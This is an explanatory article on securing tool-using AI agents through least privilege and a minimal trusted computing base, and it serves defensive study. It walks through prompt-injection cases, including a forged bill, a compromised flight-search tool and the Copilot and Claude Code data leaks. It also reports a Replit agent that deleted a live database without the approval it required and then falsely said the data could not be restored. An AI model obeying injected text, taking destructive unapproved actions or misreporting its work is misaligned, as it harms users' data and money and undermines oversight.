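# Least privilege and a minimal trusted computing base for AI agents that act on tool outputs

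## The security principles and how an agent uses tools

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task stated in ordinary language. A tool might search the web, read a file, query a database or move money between bank accounts. An ordinary program, the harness, runs the loop. It gives the model text to read, carries out the model's tool calls, and adds the result of each call, the tool output, to the text for the next round. A tool output can be a web page, a file, an email or a reply from another company's server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for just one standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of those tools take actions instead of only fetching information.

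The agent chooses its next action partly from what its tools return, so nobody can list its actions in advance, and an outsider who controls some of the returned text can influence them. Engineers faced a related problem half a century ago, when many people began to run their own programs on one shared computer and no operator could vouch for every program. Three ideas from that work now recur in research on agents. The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability defines what to protect. The trusted computing base is the set of components that this protection depends on, and least privilege limits what each component may do.

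### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. The modern triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability names the properties that these violations destroy. US federal law defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces this wording.

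An unauthorized colleague breaches confidentiality by reading a payroll file on a shared machine, integrity by raising a salary in it, and availability by crashing the machine on payday. Each property can fail without the others. Someone may be able to alter a file without being able to read it, and Saltzer and Schroeder count firing a bullet into the computer as a denial of use, even though the attacker neither reads nor changes any data.

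"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the same machine. They also called security a negative requirement, because proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and described them as warnings more than absolute rules. The discussion below relies mainly on two of them, least privilege and complete mediation.

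### Least privilege and complete mediation

A privilege is a right to perform an operation on a resource, such as writing to a specific file. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This mainly limits damage. A program that cannot write to the payroll file cannot corrupt it, whether the program has a bug, its author was malicious or its user mistyped a command. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold the misused privilege and need to be audited.

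Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder included accesses during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the owner may have withdrawn the permission since.

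Memory protection in an operating system illustrates both principles. Several programs share one processor and one memory. For whichever program is running, a hardware descriptor register holds a base, which is the lowest address the program may use, and a bound, which is how far beyond the base it may go. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, an attempt to read location 72,000 fails. The hardware provides complete mediation by checking every memory reference, and least privilege by limiting the program to its own stretch of memory.

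A single bit in the processor controls who may change the register. Only the supervisor, the core of the operating system, runs with this bit on, and the processor loads new values into the register only while the bit is on. A user program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor, at an entry point that the designers fixed beforehand. A program therefore can't get more memory without requesting it from the supervisor.

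### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Three years earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had considered a harder case, a machine that people with different security clearances could share even if one of them was hostile and could write any program they liked. The panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built its answer on the reference monitor, a checker that stands between every program and everything the program might use. The monitor consults a table. Each row belongs to a subject (a user or a program), each column to an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. If $M[s,o]$ is the cell for subject $s$ and object $o$, the monitor allows operation $p$ only when

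$$p \in M[s,o].$$

The rule is easy to state, but it is hard to make sure that nothing bypasses it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces it. It must be tamper-proof and always invoked. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

The report then applied its standard to a commercial computer, the Honeywell HIS 635, which had a bounds register much like the one described above. To read or write a device, however, a user program had to call the supervisor of the operating system, GCOS III, and most of that supervisor ran with the bounds check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checker, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It was also open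 to tampering, since testers had already broken into GCOS III several times. Anderson thought such tests could reveal flaws but were weak evidence of safety, because a system's security remains unknown when testers fail to break in.

The US Department of Defense (1985) generalised this reasoning in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard known as the Orange Book. It defines the trusted computing base, or TCB, as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. A practical test of whether a component belongs to the TCB is whether its failure could break the policy. Suppose the policy is that users cannot access one another's files. A faulty text editor can damage only the files of the person running it, so it is outside the TCB. The part of the operating system that loads the bounds register is inside, because one error there can expose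 every user's memory. In a general-purpose operating system, the TCB includes key parts of the system and may include all of it. The more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident in it, so the standard calls for a TCB as simple as its functions permit.

Two details in the standard matter for agents. First, the boundary of the TCB depends on the policy. If a rule concerns something that only an application can interpret, such as a payment, the application code that enforces the rule is part of the TCB. Second, the TCB relies on administrators to enter correct settings, such as a user's clearance. If those settings are wrong, even a flawless mechanism will enforce the wrong rules. There is disagreement about whether the language model itself belongs in the TCB.

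In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that people rely on, whether or not it deserves that reliance. One of the definitions that NIST collects describes trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations and can therefore be relied upon. NIST's glossary defines "trustworthy" as worthy of being trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements apply. Everyone who used GCOS III depended on its supervisor for protection, so the supervisor was trusted, but the break-ins showed that it was not trustworthy. A system with many trusted components is harder to defend.

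Authentication and authorisation also need to be kept separate. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, typically with a password, while authorisation means deciding whether a policy allows a particular action. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose reservation clerks may make and cancel bookings but may not print a flight's passenger list, because the airline wants the right level of management to review any police request for it. A clerk's password confirms the clerk's identity but does not give the clerk permission to print the list.

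The gap between the two widens with AI agents. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token, a digital credential that a service accepts, and still lack the authority for a specific request. A bank's server can confirm that the customer's credential on a payment order is genuine, but this check doesn't show whether the customer wanted the payment. Someone could study a conventional program's code before granting it a permission, so authorisation could serve as a rough proxy for trust in what the program would do.

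### The confused deputy

A system can authenticate everyone and check every access, and still do what an outsider wants. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) gives the standard example, a story he calls "nearly true" about an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name of this file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which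 allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every access check ran. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the customer's purpose. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the licence from the staff, with no way to specify which authority it meant to use for which file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority induces the program to use it for them.

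The obvious fixes work poorly. Making the compiler reject every file name in SYSX would block people who had good reason to send output there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Rejecting only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever the staff added another. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The company then added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. This worked until some applications needed more than two.

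Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse the privileges it needs for its job. The compiler's licence covered a whole directory when it needed only one file, STAT. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics.

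Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to BILL would have no token for it to supply, and the token the compiler used for each access would make clear whose authority applied.

### The agent loop

The discussion from here on uses one example. A user types "pay the bill in bill.txt" to an agent with tools to read files, send money from the user's bank account, and send email. The payee's account number appears only in bill.txt. An outsider may have written that file. It may have arrived as an attachment that the user saved without reading closely.

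*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as an algorithm for a family of open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is the best known of these agents. For the bill, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The request arrives at the harness as a sentence in English.
2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will read. It starts with a system prompt, made up of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes about the user, and then comes the user's sentence.
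3. The model reads the context and writes a proposed call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the file reader and bill.txt. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
4. The harness parses the proposed call and executes it.
5. The harness appends the output, in this case the full contents of bill.txt, to the context.
6. The model reads the longer context and writes the next call: send money, with an amount and an account number that it has taken from the file. The harness executes that call as well, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

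In symbols, let $C_t$ be the context at step $t$, $x_t$ the call that the model writes, and $o_t$ the output of the tool. Then

$$x_t = \mathrm{LLM}(C_t), \qquad o_t = \mathrm{run}(x_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \,\|\, x_t \,\|\, o_t,$$

where $\|$ means "followed by". Unless the harness later removes it, the text of $o_t$ remains part of the input to every later call. A file that the agent reads at the first step can affect a payment at the second and an email at the tenth.

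Outside text enters mainly through $o_t$, but it can also enter through the event that starts the loop, which may be a message from a stranger. Stored notes can carry over text from an earlier session. Some agents also load skills, which are packages of written guidance that third parties publish, and the skills' descriptions go into the system prompt. Surapani and colleagues point out that the same tool can be both a resource and a channel, as with an email inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and which lets anyone with the address put text in front of the model.

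Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent pursue someone else's aim. Suppose bill.txt contains a paragraph below the amount due saying that the payee's records are out of date and that the payer must first email the other files in the folder to a given address. If the model then calls the email tool with those files attached, a harness with no further checks will run the call, because it is well formed and the agent has an email tool.

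Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because the injected paragraph gets the agent to use its right to the user's files for an outsider who has no such right. Like the Tymshare compiler, the agent carries authority from one party while taking input from another. But the Tymshare customer could only fill in a file name, while the author of bill.txt can write anything. The compiler's code was also fixed, so a patient programmer could find every line where it opened a file. In an agent, the user's authority and the outsider's text combine inside the model's computation, which has no equivalent line to inspect.

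A better model would not be guaranteed to follow only the user and treat everything else as data, because a language model receives both instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes its output from the whole sequence. Conventional software can keep the two separate. When someone types a command into the "payment reference" field of a banking form, a properly written program stores the characters and never executes them, because the code and the contents of the field take different routes through the program. Harnesses do mark which parts of a model's input came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give those marks weight. But the marks are also tokens in the same sequence, and giving them weight is only a learned tendency, so no fixed rule prevents a sentence in a tool output from changing the agent's next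 tool call.

Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. They compare this to an operating system that does not isolate its processes, as if the bounds register were missing. System prompts usually include instructions to resist injection, but these do not replace isolation because they act only through the model, and text that arrives later in the context can override them.

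A further problem, which better training may not remove, is that the wording of a sentence often does not determine whether it is an instruction or data. For example, "Pay £240 to the account below by Friday" is an imperative, but in a bill it is also the information the user sent the agent to fetch. Whether the agent should act on it depends on what the user meant to delegate, and the user's brief request leaves much of that unclear.

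The agent can't pay the bill without relying on an untrusted tool output, because the account number appears only in the file. The simplest defence, forbidding tool outputs from influencing later actions, would therefore stop the injected email but also leave the bill unpaid. An attacker also doesn't need to inject an instruction. The outsider can send an ordinary-looking bill with their own account number in place of the supplier's, and an agent that does exactly what the user asked will pay them. The harness handles both numbers the same way, as strings of digits from a file that the user told the agent to read.

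## How tool outputs affect confidentiality, integrity and availability

The bill-paying agent breaches confidentiality if it emails the user's other files to a stranger, integrity if it pays the wrong account, and availability if it runs up a large charge for model calls without ever paying the supplier. Conventional programs fail in these ways too, but usually through separate flaws, whereas a few sentences in bill.txt could cause any of these failures in the agent.

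### Why integrity usually fails first

The legal definition of integrity is about protecting information from improper modification or destruction. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) add the agent's own behaviour to the assets to protect. The agent's actions should follow the intended goals and policies, regardless of what an attacker writes.

Like the Tymshare customer, the outsider who wrote bill.txt has to work through a deputy's authority. To reach the files or the money, the outsider must first influence a call that the agent makes, which is already a failure of integrity. The agent then carries out that call with its own access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attackers' goals into enablers, which extend an attacker's reach, and outcomes, which do the harm. Data theft, fraud and wasted resources are outcomes. Subverting the agent's behaviour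 can also be an outcome, but it often comes earlier and enables the others.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an AI travel agent. A user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and the agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised. The search result includes a note telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. If the agent follows the note, it sends the money with the user's authority. The payment tool works as designed, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong.

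### Control corruption and argument corruption

A tool output such as the bill can damage integrity in two ways. In control corruption, it changes which actions the agent takes or their order. In argument corruption, the agent takes the intended actions, but the output puts a wrong value into one of them.

| What the outsider puts in bill.txt | Calls the agent then makes | Failure |
|---|---|---|
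| Nothing; the bill is genuine | Read the file, pay the supplier | None |
| A request to email the user's other files | Read the file, email the files, pay the supplier | Control corruption, then a leak |
| A request for a second payment, to the outsider | Read the file, pay the supplier, pay the outsider | Control corruption |
| The outsider's account number in place of the supplier's | Read the file, pay the outsider | Argument corruption |

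Paying a bill doesn't require email, so the email tool can be removed, which prevents the attack in the second row. Removing it doesn't prevent the last two attacks, which use only the payment tool that the task needs. *AttriGuard* (2026) says that attacks that manipulate the arguments of authorised calls are generally harder to defend against, because restricting the toolset is ineffective when the attack and the task use the same tools.

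Argument corruption would also remain possible even if prompt injection were completely solved. A model that never obeyed an instruction found in a tool output would still pay the forged bill in the last row. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this follows from first principles, because a model can act on data only if that data influences its later outputs. They expect that reliably separating instructions from data would stop a large share of injections but not fully solve the problem.

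Fixing the agent's plan in advance has the same limit. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user asks it to pay the invoice from the day before. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. If the planner never sees the invoice's text, the instruction can't add steps, but the attacker's account number can still reach the payment, even though every step is one the user wanted. Because the agent stored the invoice, the attack can also stay inactive until Tuesday's request.

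Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, divide the subject more finely. They propose four conditions and argue that together these are enough to make an agent's execution match the user's intent:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: the values in tool calls respect rules about where they may come from and go.
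- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material does not sway the agent's conclusions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description says.

Judgment integrity covers a failure that involves no wrong call at all. One of their examples is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a better review because the paper calls itself the best work in its field. If $q$ is the user's request, $d$ the material the agent reads and $\delta$ an addition that does not change the correct answer, the agent's judgment $J$ should satisfy

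$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $d \oplus \delta$ is the material with the addition in it.

The forged bill can pass all four conditions. The user asked for the payment, and the payment tool is trustworthy. Swapping the account number changes the answer a careful reader would take from the file, so the equation does not apply to it. Data flow integrity would catch the swap only if a rule required payees' account numbers to come from a more reliable source than the bill, and here the user told the agent to use the bill. Whether the four conditions are sufficient therefore depends on how good the rules about data are, and the user's short request doesn't supply those rules. The swap can be detected only with information from elsewhere, such as the account number on last month's payment.

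### Confidentiality

An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives this combination its usual name. The outsider influences the agent through the untrusted content. Without an external channel, the agent may still collect the data but can't send it to the outsider.

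The bill-paying agent has all three: it can read the user's folder, one file in that folder may come from a stranger, and it can send email. Each tool and each call looks reasonable when reviewed separately. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists combining plausible calls into an unsafe workflow as a separate failure, alongside choosing the wrong tool, passing unsafe arguments and trusting malicious output.

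Outward channels are the hardest of the three to list. Willison notes that a tool can pass data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Even the payment tool might leak data if it lets the agent write a reference that the recipient will see. Removing the email tool would therefore make a leak from the bill agent harder but not impossible.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work email and documents. The attacker sent the user a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, the instructions led it to search for sensitive information and hide what it found in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. The researchers judge that the attack broke three principles. It broke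 least privilege and complete mediation because Copilot carried out searches prompted by a document of unknown origin and did not verify with the user that each step was authorised. It also broke secure information flow, which requires that information move only from sources to destinations that a policy permits.

The leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed a similar path on a developer's own computer. Hidden instructions in a code file led the agent to read credentials for online services, such as API keys, and send them to an outside server. Claude Code normally asked for approval before running commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it could run some listed commands without asking, and one of those could send data out. Christodorescu and colleagues say this broke secure information flow, and also least privilege, since the agent may not need every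 command, with unrestricted arguments, at all times. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the blog post that disclosed the flaw, Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the official record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and states that current users are unaffected.

They do not list complete mediation among the principles that the Claude Code leak broke. That seems right, because the approval mechanism was in place and the error was in the list. The Orange Book's warning about wrong settings applies here.

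Vulnerability records can obscure the role of integrity in an attack. The entry for this flaw in the public database OSV, *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), rates the effect on the vulnerable system as high for confidentiality and none for integrity or availability. The rating is reasonable if integrity refers to stored data, since the attack only needed to read files. But it doesn't record that the secrets left the machine because an outsider's text determined which commands the agent ran.

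Fixes tend to protect confidentiality but not integrity. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which outsiders could steer an agent into leaking data, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This stops the theft, but outsiders can still steer the agent. Willison's June 2025 list includes a Copilot leak from August 2024 and another from the weeks before he wrote it.

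Closing outward channels also doesn't protect against the forged bill, where the loss is money. Meta adapted the trifecta to cover such cases in its Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. A payment changes state, so the bill-paying agent has all three properties even without an email tool, and it needs all three to pay a bill from a file by itself.

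### Availability: runaway consumption

Saltzer and Schroeder's denial of use takes a financial form when every model call costs money. An agent can stay online and finish the task while using many times the necessary resources. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call deliberately causing this overuse "Denial of Cash".

The agent loop makes this easy because outputs stay in the context. If a tool output of $n$ tokens arrives at step $t$ and the model makes its last call at step $T$, rereading the output adds

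$$n\,(T - t)$$

tokens of input. An output of 30,000 tokens at step 2 of a 12-step task adds 300,000. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, distinguish three attacks on this process. An attacker can plant material in several outputs so that it accumulates in the context, return one enormous output, or return errors that make the agent keep retrying.

All three attacks were tested on τ²-bench, a set of tasks such as airline and retail customer service, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. An agent without the proposed defence used 179,400 tokens in normal conditions. Four false timeout errors raised this to 218,300, four planted outputs of 128 KiB each raised it to 274,700, and a single output of 512 KiB raised it to 912,800. The agent normally completed 76% of tasks, but only 57% with the four planted outputs and 43% with the four false errors.

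Their defence sets a token budget outside the agent. Before each model call, a gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use and sends it only if that amount fits within the remaining budget. Retrying a step does not renew its budget. In normal conditions, the completion rate stayed at 76% and token use rose by 0.2%. Against the 512 KiB output, the defence cut token use by 76.9%, and completion was only 3 percentage points lower than for the undefended agent. It did worse against the four planted outputs, where it cut token use by 22.5% but lowered completion from 57% to 43%.

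A budget limits the bill, but an attacker can still use it up and leave the task unfinished. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside a separate reserve, which never refills, for resuming interrupted steps. Across all attack strengths, the agent with this reserve completed 58% of tasks under accumulating outputs, 64% under oversized outputs and 55% under false errors, compared with 21%, 23% and 31% without it. A simple cut-off would therefore have limited the user's spending but left most tasks unfinished.

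Runaway consumption is also the main exception to the rule that integrity fails first. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), malicious tool servers drew agents into long exchanges that raised the cost per query by up to 658 times, while the agents still completed their tasks correctly. These experiments used an emulator with prepared tool responses, so costs in real deployments may differ. The attacks could still count as integrity failures, since the tool outputs changed the sequence of calls. The attacks in *OTora* (2026) are harder to classify that way, because they make the model reason for much longer without altering the outcome of the task.

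Truthful tool outputs can also use up an agent's turns. *OverServe* (2026) tested a tool that truthfully reported the status of a background process. The agent made five calls in total when the process was quiet, but when updates kept arriving, it checked the status 36 times and reached its limit of 40 turns in every run. In another test, the user asked the agent to start a reconciliation of directory records and confirm that it had fully finished. Continuous changes raised the number of calls from five to 42. A filter for lies or hidden instructions would find neither, because the agent was waiting, as the user had asked, for a process that didn't settle.

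### Availability: destruction without an attacker

The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists both hostile inputs and errors that compound over a long task among the causes of agents acting outside their intended scope. One of the best-known accidents involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing a programming agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system (Fortune, 2025).

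When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an explanation that it had "panicked" after queries returned nothing and had run commands without the approval its instructions required. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but if this account is right, an ordinary empty tool output helped trigger the deletion. The agent also output a false statement that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. The deletion violated integrity because it destroyed data, and availability because the data was inaccessible until the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the false statement, the loss of availability could have become permanent.

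The code freeze was an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database during it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better recovery of earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. The separation applies least privilege, so a misread instruction or an empty query result can no longer lead the agent to delete the live database. A working recovery system instead shortens the loss of availability after the damage is done.

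### Availability: defences that block legitimate work

A defence that stops the agent from paying a genuine bill also denies the user something they are entitled to. Researchers usually record this as a loss of benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when not under attack. Girrens and Wang measured the loss on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks and injection attacks. Their system labels each value with how secret and how trustworthy it is, and rejects plans in which a sensitive action would depend on an untrusted value. With these checks on, attack success fell to zero, but benign utility also fell, from 53.0% to 29.0%. This was mainly because many legitimate tasks need an action to depend on outside data, such as paying the amount shown on a bill to the account it lists.

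Defences that cannot isolate an injection may let attackers stop an agent's work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and found that only six could isolate a suspicious passage or anything smaller. Eight reject the whole execution when they detect an attack. If such a defence protected the bill-paying agent, an outsider could stop the supplier from being paid by adding an obvious injection to the bill. Wang and colleagues also tested eight defences and found that some refuse so early that the agent becomes unusable for complex tasks. Earlier benchmarks made such defences look better than they were because the user's prompt fully specified most of the test tasks, so a defence could discard tool outputs with little effect on the results.

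Availability receives much less attention than the other two properties. All 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed protect integrity and 17 protect confidentiality, but none protects availability. Of the 37 attack papers in the same review, 30 target integrity, four confidentiality and two availability. The review covers papers up to October 2025, so it predates the token budgets of Chen and colleagues, but several prominent studies also leave out availability. Girrens and Wang define an attacker's objectives as altering the plan, corrupting a sensitive action and leaking secrets, while Zhang and colleagues consider privacy loss and harmful actions. None of the 11 real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse targets availability. The four conditions of Qu and colleagues all concern integrity, so an agent could meet them all and still use up its budget by repeatedly checking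 a status page.

*OTora*, a study of resource exhaustion, counts an agent that fails early as a success for the defence, because the attacker wanted it to keep running. A filter that refused every bill would therefore have an attack success rate of zero in tests of either injection or exhaustion, and the damage would appear only in benign utility.

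## Which components must be trusted, and how to reduce them

For agents, it helps to use a stricter test for whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), one that treats the component as hostile rather than merely faulty. The test assumes that an attacker controls everything the component does and knows how the rest of the system works. If the security policy still holds, the component is outside the TCB. The test also covers accidents, since a hostile component could do on purpose anything that a faulty one does by mistake.

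The bill-paying agent does badly on this test because nearly everything it uses is inside the TCB. Suppose the user's policy allows payments only to accounts the user has approved, and no more than £500 a day in total. The harness runs any well-formed call, so the policy exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, and a hostile model could pay anyone. The system prompt, the stored notes, the tool descriptions and the text of bill.txt, which a stranger may have written, all influence what the model writes, so whoever controls any of them might also cause a forbidden payment.

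Now suppose a developer moves payments into a small separate program that runs under its own user account. No other program can read the bank credential or change the file that lists the approved bank accounts and the daily limit. The harness can only send it requests, each with an account number and an amount, and the program refuses any request that names an unapproved account or would exceed the daily limit. The user edits the list through this program, not through the agent.

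| Component | What it could do if hostile | Inside the TCB for the payment rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Request any payment | No |
| System prompt | Change what the model requests | No |
| Harness | Invent, alter or drop requests | No |
| File and email tools | Return false text, send the wrong emails | No |
| Tool descriptions | Mislead the model about what a tool does | No |
| Memory | Influence requests in later sessions | No |
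| Model provider | Return any text as the model's output | No |
| Payment program | Ignore the list and the limit | Yes |
| Policy file | Approve an outsider's account | Yes |
| Credential store | Give another program access to the bank | Yes |
| Host computer | Let any program read the credential or edit the list | Yes |
| User | Approve the wrong account | Yes |

The model is no longer in the TCB because it can no longer send money by itself, though it is no more reliable than before. The harness is out of the TCB for the same reason, and it is usually far larger than a program that compares two numbers with a list.

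These answers hold only for this one rule. If the policy is that nobody but the user may see the user's files, and the model runs on a company's servers, the model provider is in the TCB because it receives the contents of every file the agent reads. The harness and the email tool are also in the TCB. If the policy is that the agent pays what the user really owes, the model itself is in the TCB because it decides which bill to pay and how much. A claim that a system has a small TCB therefore means little unless its designer states the policy.

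The approval screen is a trusted component that is easy to overlook. When a user must confirm a new account number, a hostile harness can display the supplier's number and submit the outsider's. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that can add tools and skills to themselves. When the runtime's optional graphical interface is enabled, the paper counts the interface and every library it depends on as part of the TCB. Local tools cause a similar problem. Agent libOS trusts each tool provider only within a declared boundary, but a tool server running as an ordinary program on the user's machine can access whatever the user's account can, regardless of the tool server's description.

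### Why a model makes a poor member of the TCB

Many agents leave the model inside the trusted computing base. Their developers use training and system prompt instructions to make it refuse dangerous requests, and rely on those refusals. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that marks memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Defences against an entire class of attacks depend on that bit, and they would be much weaker if it worked only most of the time.

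Their example is a checker that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If it fails with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this gives an attacker a 50% chance of success within 69 tries, 63% within 100, and 95% within 300. If the model failed only once in a thousand tries, the attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance, which is still easy for someone who can send emails or publish web pages automatically.

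Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over texts, where one in a hundred always gets past the check and the rest never do. Sending a single text 300 times succeeds with probability 1%, while sending 300 different texts succeeds with probability 95%. The first success also gives the attacker a text that works every time against everyone who uses the same model. Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts. Defenders can limit $n$ by noticing the failures and blocking the sender.

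Adding a second check helps less when both checks tend to miss the same attacks. Two checks that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But if both are language models reading the same text, an attack that gets past one may well get past the other.

Christodorescu and colleagues also object that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. They add that because a model computes with continuous numbers, attackers can use optimisation methods to search for harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation. Attackers have repeatedly adapted to and bypassed defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious instructions.

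The model lacks a tiny bound on its failure rate that holds even when an attacker chooses the input. Chance alone doesn't rule out such a bound. A bank credential may rest on a secret 128-bit key, which an attacker could guess, but one guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$ and a wrong guess gives no help with the next. Removing the model's randomness by always taking its most likely output wouldn't help much, because the attacker could search for a text that works and then reuse it with the same result every time. Cryptographers get their bounds by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, and Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the corresponding assumption for agents could be.

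Ordinary software also fails, which is a fair argument against large checkers. Testers broke into the supervisor of GCOS III several times, although it was deterministic. A badly written checker may well stop fewer attacks than a good model does. But programmers can make a checker small, and when they repair a bug, the input that exploited it stops working for good. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the operating system kernel seL4 as evidence that people can rigorously prove isolation and access control for a relatively small body of code. Retraining a model, by contrast, changes its behaviour on many inputs at once, and nobody can establish which related attacks still work.

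A model that refuses 99% of attacks is still worth having as one layer of defence. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting its decisions with reliable information from other sources, and cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They call building provable guarantees on a probabilistic TCB "challenging—perhaps impossible" and list it among the field's open problems.

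### Where recent designs draw the boundary

Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and system prompt in the TCB, along with the sandboxes and validators that control tool execution, the store of secrets, and the index of private documents from which the agent retrieves text. They exclude user inputs and tool outputs. Yet in the same passage they call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before execution.

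The two statements are consistent if the concern about weights is tampering, for example by someone who swaps in a version with a hidden trigger. Under the hostile-component test, though, if the validators stop every forbidden action, even tampered weights can't break the policy and don't need to be in the trusted computing base. If the validators miss some, the system relies on the model's outputs even though its designers call them untrusted.

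Agent libOS puts the model's output outside the trusted computing base (TCB), along with skills, code the agent writes, repository contents and replies from remote services. Its rule is that an agent may change what it can ask for, but cannot by doing so change what it may affect or where information may flow. An injected paragraph can still alter the model's plan, and Zhang does not claim to prevent that. The TCB is still not small, since it includes the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the person who approves a request.

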